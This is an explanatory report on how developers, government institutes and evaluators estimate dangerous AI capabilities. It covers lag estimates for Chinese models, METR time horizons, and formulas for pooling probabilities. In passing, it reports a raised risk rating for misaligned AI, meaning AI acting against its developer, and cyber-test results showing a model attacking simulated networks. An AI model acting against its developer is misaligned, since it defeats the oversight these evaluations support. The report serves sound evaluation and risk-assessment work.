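# Reconciling conflicting estimates of dangerous AI capabilities

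## What the estimates are and three ways to combine them

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed with the AI company Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

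A dangerous-capability estimate is a judgement of how well an AI system can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer networks. AI developers, outside evaluators and government institutes make these estimates, and they often disagree about the same system. Someone who has to act on the estimates can ask the estimators to agree on one figure, combine their figures with a formula, or compare the figures alongside the reasons they differ. These methods can give different answers from the same estimates, so it matters which is most accurate.

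### Scores, probabilities and verdicts

An estimate may be a test score, a probability of harm, or a verdict on whether a system has crossed a threshold. People often confuse these.

A score describes performance on a fixed set of tasks. For instance, Anthropic's test CoBench measures how often a model finds the root cause of technical problems that the company's staff have already solved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, and that Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85% (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

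Converting a score into a probability of harm requires further assumptions about who would use the system, what they already have and what else stands in their way. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats a skill as dangerous only when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. The same model may therefore add a lot of risk when a well-equipped laboratory uses it and very little when a novice does. In biology, the gap between a score and practical success can be wide. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But when 153 people tried multi-stage work in a real laboratory, AI had no significant effect on whether they finished it. That trial used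 models from mid-2025, and its result may not hold for later ones.

A verdict compares the evidence with a threshold that a developer or government set beforehand. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets one for the automation of AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities advance at double the earlier rate (two years' progress in one) and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale (computing power and better algorithms combined), a doubled rate would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). A verdict on the second condition therefore requires a measured rate, a baseline and a judgement about causes, and people can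 disagree about any of the three.

Suppose a developer puts the current rate at 1.9 times the baseline and an evaluator puts it at 2.1. Such figures are so rough that the two estimates practically agree, yet the developer concludes that the threshold, a doubling, has not been crossed and the evaluator concludes that it has. Both may still think a catastrophe unlikely, because Anthropic treats a doubling as a "potential early warning" of a far steeper acceleration, not as the danger itself. But once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed this threshold, its policy requires a full outside review of any risk report whose public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. In August 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported, Anthropic held that it had not yet reached the doubling, but with less confidence than before.

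Probabilities of harm are the scarcest of the three. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's admission that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood of harm from automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mostly uses words such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The report raised the rating for misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz objects that nobody has strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium". His objection is fair, because two readers can accept the word "low" while one takes it to mean one chance in a hundred and the other one in a hundred thousand.

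### Who makes the estimates, and what for

Developers have the most information, including unreleased models, training records and logs of how their own staff use AI. They use their estimates to decide what to build, what to release and how strongly to protect it. At Anthropic, internal specialists draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect development and release.

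METR says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. Its access to information varies widely. It tested several models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek without the company's involvement. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers the same level of access to its internal systems as employees. Even with this access, METR could not settle every question. It wrote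 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure of it.

Government institutes work for ministers and officials. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. It advises policymakers on current and emerging risks and shares findings with allied governments. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and has tested some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. CSIS wants CAISI to coordinate tests, run with other agencies and the national laboratories, that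 compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a given model.

Different mistakes also harm these parties. A developer that overestimates a danger delays a product needlessly, while a government that underestimates one may be unprepared. Two parties with the same evidence, and even the same probability, may therefore want to set different thresholds, and better measurement will not remove that kind of disagreement.

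### The same three opinions in three formats

Suppose we want to know whether a certain model had crossed its developer's threshold by 1 July. The developer gives a probability of 10%, a government institute 25% and an evaluator 40%.

A negotiated estimate is one figure or wording that the parties agree on through discussion and then publish, such as "We put the probability at 20%." The same procedure could produce a different figure. If the evaluator shows the others a serious flaw in a test, they might all move to 50%, above anyone's starting point. If the developer has more bargaining power because it controls the data or the publication, they might settle on 12% with no new evidence. A reader who sees only the published sentence cannot tell whether evidence or bargaining power produced the figure. The parties can also agree on a word, such as "unlikely", while each keeps its own number.

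Statistical pooling combines separately given estimates by a formula fixed in advance. The simplest formula is the average:

(10% + 25% + 40%) / 3 = 25%

Other formulas give more weight to some parties or treat extreme answers differently, and the choice of formula can change the result. Under any of them, nobody can bargain over the outcome once the figures are in. The parties may exchange evidence before pooling, as long as each then gives its own figure.

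A dissent-preserving format keeps the disagreement in the published report. Here it might read: "Developer 10%, government institute 25%, evaluator 40%. The evaluator includes unreleased models when it measures the rate of progress; the developer doubts that the recent rise will last." Readers can then see what evidence would bring the estimates together. The report could combine this format with pooling by also printing the 25% average at the top. In its policy, Anthropic similarly asks outside reviewers to state publicly whether they disagree with any key claim in a risk report, and why, but the company still makes the decision.

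### How to judge accuracy

Bias is error that leans in one direction, and random error is scatter. If the true rate of progress is 2.0 times the baseline and a team's repeated measurements are 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0, their average is 1.8. The team has a bias of −0.2, and the spread around 1.8 is its random error. Averaging across several teams reduces random error as long as their mistakes are not all the same. It does not reduce a bias that every team shares, such as one caused by giving the model too little computing time in the test.

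The usual standard for probabilities is calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. But a forecaster who knows that a quarter of such questions come out "yes" can be perfectly calibrated by answering 25% every time, which doesn't help anyone tell one case from another.

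The Brier score captures both qualities. For each question, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the difference; then average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe, so the rule itself gives nobody a reason to shade an answer. Applied to the question about the threshold, it gives these scores:

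| Estimate | Score if the model had crossed | Score if it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Government institute, 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Evaluator, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Negotiated figure, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Simple average, 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |

One question proves little, since the developer scores best or worst depending on its answer. Averages over many questions are steadier. If 25 of 100 similar questions turn out "yes", someone who always said 25% would average 0.1875, better than the 0.21 for someone who always said 10% or always said 40%. The dissent-preserving report isn't in the table because it has no single figure to score, but it lets readers score each party separately and learn over the years whom to trust. With a negotiated figure, they can do this only if the parties also keep their original answers.

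### When the outcome never comes

All of this needs outcomes, and for catastrophes there are hardly any. The probabilities can also be tiny. *Responsible Scaling*, an earlier proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggested tying developers' thresholds to yearly probabilities, with 0.01% as one possible value. Suppose one party puts the risk at 0.01% a year and another at 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.9% if the first party is right and still about 90% if the second is. Ten such years would therefore be only weak evidence for the first estimate over the second, and both parties would get nearly perfect Brier scores.

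Safeguards make it even harder to check these estimates against outcomes. IAPS meant its threshold to apply to a model's risk before safeguards, but the public normally gets the model with safeguards in place. If nothing terrible happens, a Brier score can't distinguish a warning that was wrong from one that helped prevent the harm.

Researchers fall back on questions that do get answered. The most direct substitute is a later and better measurement, as when the laboratory trial followed the study of written protocols. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate to support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. This substitute may be growing less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues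 (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Near-term forecasts are another substitute. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. A forecaster can predict next year's lag and learn within the year whether the prediction was right. Forecasts of the pace of AI progress can be checked in a similar way. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic, published in November, was about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. This is evidence against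 the forecast, but it is weaker than the central figures suggest because the two ranges meet at about 1.3 and METR's figure is itself an estimate.

Researchers can also ask the same people questions with known answers, which at least identifies those who are badly overconfident. This would be a useful check on the staff surveys that developers cite as evidence, since METR warns, based on its own earlier research, that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. But skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. An expert who predicts next year's test scores well may still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about the risk of a catastrophe.

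## When testers measure the same model and get different answers

On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. (The final version came out on 13 August, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.) Over the next three months, DeepSeek and two government institutes compared the preview with the most capable models available at the time and reached different conclusions.

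CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in five subjects and concluded that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about 8 months old. CAISI added that, according to DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about 2 months old. DeepSeek itself reported a larger gap than this comparison suggests. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company wrote that the model fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), and it put the lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months". Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations read the same report to mean that V4 Pro matched models about half a year old.

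CAISI's reading still has some basis in DeepSeek's table. The table gives scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on 21 benchmarks. V4 Pro is ahead on 8 of them, and many of the differences are small. The 2-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's scores, which DeepSeek itself interpreted more modestly.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, covers only cyber skills. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, and V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 5 months before it. AISI also ran a long simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro did worse on this than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model 7 months older that was not itself at the cyber frontier. That implies a lag of more than 7 months, although AISI treats this result as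 weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

| Source of the estimate | Basis | Closest match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, reading DeepSeek's data | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek | Standard reasoning benchmarks | Slightly below GPT-5.4 | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attack | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
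| CAISI | Five subjects combined | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

### How CAISI's scale works

CAISI combines its benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time, from the record of who answered what correctly. In CAISI's version the AI models are the students. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

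p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

If two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out when we divide one model's odds by the other's. The ratio depends only on the difference between their capabilities, so CAISI can place models on one scale even if they did not all take the same tests. It stretches the scale so that 400 points mean tenfold odds:

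odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also came out in April, scored 1260.

| Comparison | Difference | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 over V4 Pro | 199 points | 3.1 | 2.5 to 3.9 |
| GPT-5.5 over Opus 4.6 | 261 points | 4.5 | 3.6 to 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 over V4 Pro | 460 points | 14 | 11 to 18 |

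The ranges combine CAISI's margins of error, 27 or 28 points for each model, on the assumption that the errors are independent.

An odds ratio of 14 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 14 times V4 Pro's, not that it solves 14 times as many tasks. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 93%. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, the figures are 26% and 61%. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, all three models nearly always succeed, so their results differ little.

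CAISI converts points to months by plotting each model's score against its release date and finding how much earlier US models reached the same level. This lag measures the age of the matching US model, not the distance to today's best one. The frontier moved a long way between Opus 4.6 in February and GPT-5.5 in April, which made V4 Pro's disadvantage in odds much larger. But its match was still GPT-5, which was no older than before. A lag can therefore stay at 8 months while the capability gap grows, which may partly explain why trackers disagree about the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows the US lead widening, with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which shows it staying roughly constant. The two use different benchmarks and scales, so both could be right.

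The formula also assumes that a single number can describe a model. If Opus 4.6 has the higher θ, it should have the better chance on every task. CAISI's results don't fit this neatly:

| Benchmark | Subject | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 44% | 60% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |
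| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% |
| Three competition sets | Mathematics | 96–97% | 92–95% |

V4 Pro did better than Opus 4.6 in mathematics, about as well in science, and much worse in cyber and abstract reasoning. Its score of 800 averages over these areas, and weighting them differently would produce a different score and lag.

### Differences of question

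CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight, which is reasonable for comparing Chinese and American AI in general. But an official preparing for cyberattacks has no reason to count competition mathematics. AISI wrote its study for readers like that official, since defenders can use the lag to estimate how long they have before today's best cyber skills may be available without safeguards. The two institutes can therefore give different figures for V4 Pro without contradicting each other.

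Both institutes measured the cyber skills of another Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which provides a check on this explanation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was 6 months older, but its cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was 4 months older. AISI, using its own short tasks, also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6. The institutes agreed when both measured cyber skills, and CAISI's own estimate of the model's lag was 2 months longer for overall capability.

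The estimated lag also depends on the reference model. CAISI found V4 Pro close to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model that scored 749. Counting from the release of GPT-5.4 mini would give a much shorter lag than 8 months. CAISI and AISI avoid this by counting from frontier models, but the frontier models in cyber may differ from those in mathematics.

Testers can also compare models at equal amounts of text or at equal cost, and the results may differ. AISI used equal amounts of text, allowing every model up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) for each run of the long simulated attack. At advertised prices, such a run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so the price of one Opus run would cover about 70 runs of V4 Pro. A comparison at equal cost might therefore be more favorable to V4 Pro, which is DeepSeek's model. But the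 extra runs might make no difference if the model stalls at a step it can't get past in any number of attempts.

### Disagreements about fact

Some of the gap remains when the subject and the reference model are the same. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, practically a tie. CAISI measured 74% and 79%. Both were trying to measure how many of these problems the model can solve, but their results for V4 Pro differ by more than 6 points.

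The most likely causes are the token budget and the agent software, which is the program that lets a model use tools and work in steps. DeepSeek used its own agent software with two tools and allowed up to 500 steps. CAISI used a standard agent from Inspect, an open-source testing framework developed by AISI, and a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and budget. CAISI checked that it was running the model correctly by repeating GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that needs no agent. It scored the model at 90%, and DeepSeek had reported 90.1%, so a faulty installation probably doesn't explain the software result.

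The weighted budget is less generous than it sounds. CAISI counts output tokens in full, unique input tokens at 23% and all input tokens at 2%. An agent usually rereads its earlier work at each step, so its total input grows quickly. Suppose it writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 unique ones, but rereading brings its total input to 10 million. The cost is

200,000 + (0.23 × 400,000) + (0.02 × 10,000,000) = 492,000

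which nearly exhausts the budget. A model that works in many small steps may run out sooner than one that takes a few large ones, even if it could have solved the problem eventually.

This is a problem of capability elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a system's best performance. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with a mathematics prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its set-up for them. But better elicitation may raise every model's score without changing their order. When AISI repeated its short cyber tests with a larger set of 96 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

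DeepSeek and CAISI also have different evidence on whether V4 Pro's results carry over to unfamiliar tasks. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to its list before it saw any results, which left less room for selection, political or otherwise. CAISI also included two tests that outsiders can't freely see. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public software benchmark and by 16 on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. We would expect this pattern if V4 Pro had seen public test problems in training, or if DeepSeek had tuned it towards well-known benchmarks.

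But the pattern has other possible explanations. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language, while SWE-Bench Verified tests whether it can repair existing code, and V4 Pro may be worse at rewriting. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, and slightly better than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience, a public test that DeepSeek didn't include in its table. To isolate the effect of secrecy, testers would need new private problems written to the same specification as the public ones. If V4 Pro's score fell by 10 points on the new set and Opus 4.6's did not, familiarity with the old problems would be the best explanation.

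### One model tested by two institutes together

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI removed many of these differences by jointly testing Kimi K3, a model the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. A week after the release, the institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting K3, which was not yet available for download.

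The institutes used two tests, one that each had already worked with. CAISI had run ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, on GLM-5.2, and "The Last Ones" was the simulated network attack from AISI's study. The institutes disabled the outer safeguards of the US models so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact average for the leading US models on ExploitBench.

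| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks completed at the most severe level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress in the simulated attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

The British and American institutes jointly concluded that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the most recent frontier models and above GLM-5.2. Both endorsed every finding, and neither gave a separate verdict. They did not express the difference as a lag in months. Their conclusion is a negotiated wording in the sense used in the first section, but they published the scores with it, so readers can check that the evidence supports it. Because the gaps between the models were so large, the institutes probably had little to disagree about.

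The institutes had more room to differ over what a rarer result meant. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. One success in ten shows that the model can complete this simulation, but not how often it would, because the result is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. One institute might have stressed the success and the other the nine failures, but readers can't tell from a joint text.

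Institutes that share a method also share its errors. The simulated network has no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. If this makes models look more dangerous than they would be against a real company, both institutes have overestimated the danger, and their agreement doesn't make the estimate more reliable. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is also more uncertain than those of other models because it is based on ExploitBench alone. Even repeating the same test on the same model can produce a noticeably different result. The joint ExploitBench figure for GLM-5.2 was 3 points higher than the 21.4% CAISI had measured about two weeks earlier, with a margin of 0.9 points.

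### How uncertain one evaluator can be

METR works with a single method and still has a wide range of uncertainty. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve for each model:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, α reflects the model's capability, and β is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are zero at a 50% chance of success, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). CAISI infers a task's difficulty from the models' results, whereas METR sets it by human time, which has the advantage of giving an answer in hours.

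*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings. Time horizons had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's account of METR's findings, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the range for this one model covers about 15 months of progress, more than twice the 6 months between the lowest and highest figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

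The range is so wide mainly because the test had become too easy. When a model solves nearly every task, the results establish a minimum for its ability but can't show how far above that it is. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human completion times for them are more often guesses. By May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

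Several choices within the method add to the uncertainty. METR (2026) estimated in a March note that the selection of about 230 tasks could double or halve a horizon. Using other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The human times are also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. METR also normally counts only the people who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. However, METR thinks its human times are probably too long because its testers lack the background knowledge of people who do such work every day, and correcting for that would lower the horizons.

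Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are much more reliable than estimates of how long they are. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the growth from one model to the next stays the same. ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though he could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they show that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

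In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published METR's updated measurements. METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Longer tasks allow the suite to measure more capable models, but timing several people on work that takes weeks is expensive, so the difficulty ratings rely more on estimates. Open-ended tasks involve human judges, who may disagree.

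Results on the new tasks also varied with the kind of work. Time horizons kept growing exponentially on tasks that a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automating AI research would require both judgement and the skills used in checkable tasks. Analysts who accept all of METR's results could still disagree about how close a model is to automating this research, depending on how much they expect progress on checkable tasks to improve models' judgement.

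### What to settle before combining the figures

Suppose someone averaged the five lags for DeepSeek V4 Pro, taking 4.5 months for DeepSeek's range and 7 for AISI's long simulation:

(2 + 4.5 + 5 + 7 + 8) / 5 = 5.3 months

The result mixes general capability with cyber skills and counts DeepSeek's data twice, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. It doesn't help a defender who wants to know about long attacks, for which the evidence points to more than 7 months. Negotiators starting from the same five figures would have the same problem. The parties first need to agree on the subject, the type of user, the budget and which models count as the frontier. If they want different things, they should publish separate answers.

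DeepSeek and CAISI could resolve some of the remaining disagreement by running V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified with both kinds of agent software and both budgets, which makes eight combinations. If V4 Pro scored about 80% with DeepSeek's software at both budgets, the software would explain the difference. If it reached that score only with the larger budget, CAISI's budget limit would explain it. Either result would be more informative than averaging the two existing scores to get 77%.

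Such experiments wouldn't settle every disagreement. Testers can't measure performance on tasks harder than their hardest ones, and they can't tell from scores alone how a real defended network would change the outcome. People with the same data have to use judgement on these points. Combining their estimates may help, though less if they all relied on the same tests.

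## The mathematics of averaging, sharing evidence and bargaining

Suppose a developer, a government institute and an evaluator have agreed to estimate the probability that a certain model could give a terrorist group decisive help with a biological weapon. The developer's estimate is 2%, the institute's is 10% and the evaluator's is 40%. A regulator will restrict the model if the combined estimate is 15% or more.

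The regulator could use any of four common formulas. Two of them work with odds, so that 10% becomes 10/90, or 0.11.

| Method | Formula | Result | Restrict the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 17.3% | Yes |
| Median | Middle estimate | 10% | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | odds = (odds₁ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n) | 10.3% | No |
| Extremised mean of odds | odds = (geometric mean of odds)^d, here with d = 1.5 | 3.7% | No |

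A regulator who chose the formula after seeing the estimates could therefore also choose the decision. The choice of formula would matter less if the threshold were 50%. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has its world* that, for two estimates, the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds always fall on the same side of 50%. But thresholds for catastrophic risks tend to be much lower, such as the 0.01% a year that IAPS suggested.

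### What each formula assumes

The linear pool is the ordinary average, and it is exactly right when each estimate describes a different case and only one of the cases is real. Suppose nobody knows whether the terrorist group has no trained biologists, a few, or a full laboratory team, and each is equally likely. If the chances of decisive help in those cases are 2%, 10% and 40%, the overall chance is their average, 17.3%. If the group is much more likely to have no biologists, that case should get more weight. Organisers can also weight experts by their past accuracy.

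But the developer, the institute and the evaluator are estimating the same case, each with partial information. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that a weighted average is always suboptimal here because it doesn't add up what the forecasters know. The linear pool also depends heavily on the highest figure when probabilities are small. The average of 0.01% and 1% is about 0.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 0.1%.

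The median works well when a minority of estimates may be badly wrong. If the evaluator mistakenly reported 95% instead of 40%, the linear pool would rise from 17.3% to 35.7% and the geometric mean of odds from 10.3% to 26%. The median would stay at 10%. But if the evaluator has run a decisive test and the others haven't, the median discards the most informed estimate.

To find the geometric mean of odds, we multiply the three odds and take the cube root:

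(0.0204 × 0.1111 × 0.6667)^(1/3) = 0.115

Converting back to a probability gives 0.115 / 1.115 = 10.3%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this method is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. Log-odds are a natural scale for evidence because a given piece of evidence adds the same amount to them whatever probability a person starts with. The formula therefore averages how strong each person thinks the evidence is, which makes sense if everyone has seen the same evidence but interprets it differently.

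It also gives the same answer whether the parties pool their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a new test result is four times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is not. Multiplying the pooled odds by four gives a probability of 31.5%, and so does multiplying each party's odds by four and then pooling. With the linear pool, pooling first gives 46% and updating first gives 37%.

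Extremising moves the pooled estimate further from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by a factor *d* greater than 1:

pooled log-odds = d × average log-odds = 1.5 × (−2.16) = −3.25

This converts to 3.7%. Extremising is meant to correct for the fact that each person has only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly, so the group has grounds to be more confident than its average member. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows, for a closely related pool, that a small amount of extremising is more likely to help than to harm when forecasters have different information. If the estimators are overconfident, extremising may make the pooled estimate worse. Tammet and colleagues show that when two people with independent evidence each report twice the log-odds their evidence justifies, the correct factor is exactly 1,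 which means no extremising.

The figure of 3.7% has a further problem. It is lower than two of the three estimates, and it makes sense only if 50% was a reasonable estimate before anyone looked at the evidence. Suppose the three parties had all started from 5%. Their average of 10.3% would then mean that the evidence, taken together, points towards danger, and extremising should raise the figure. We can do this by stretching the distance from the starting point:

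pooled log-odds = starting log-odds + d × (average log-odds − starting log-odds)

Starting from 5% with the same factor of 1.5 gives 14.5%, which is nearly four times as high and just below the regulator's threshold. Organisers who extremise estimates of rare dangers need to state the starting point they assume.

### Why an average beats its average member

Whatever its faults, the linear pool comes with a guarantee. Its squared error is never greater than the average squared error of the people in it. Write *m* for the average of the estimates and *o* for the outcome, 1 if the model is dangerous and 0 if it is not. Each person's error has two parts:

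pᵢ − o = (pᵢ − m) + (m − o)

Squaring both sides gives

(pᵢ − o)² = (pᵢ − m)² + (m − o)² + 2(pᵢ − m)(m − o)

Now average this over everyone. The last term disappears, because the distances above the average exactly cancel the distances below it. Rearranging what remains gives

(m − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − m)²

In words, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the estimates. For 2%, 10% and 40%, the numbers are:

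| | If the model is dangerous | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of the three parties | 0.710 | 0.057 |
| Variance of their estimates | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Squared error of the average | 0.683 | 0.030 |

The guarantee applies only when the pool is compared with the average member. If the model is not dangerous, the developer's squared error is 0.0004 and the institute's is 0.01, so both do better than the pool. To benefit from this, the regulator would need to know beforehand whom to trust.

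The guarantee doesn't extend to other formulas either. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) notes that the identity fails when someone measures squared error but combines the estimates in another way. If the model is dangerous, the median's squared error is 0.81, worse than the average member's 0.71.

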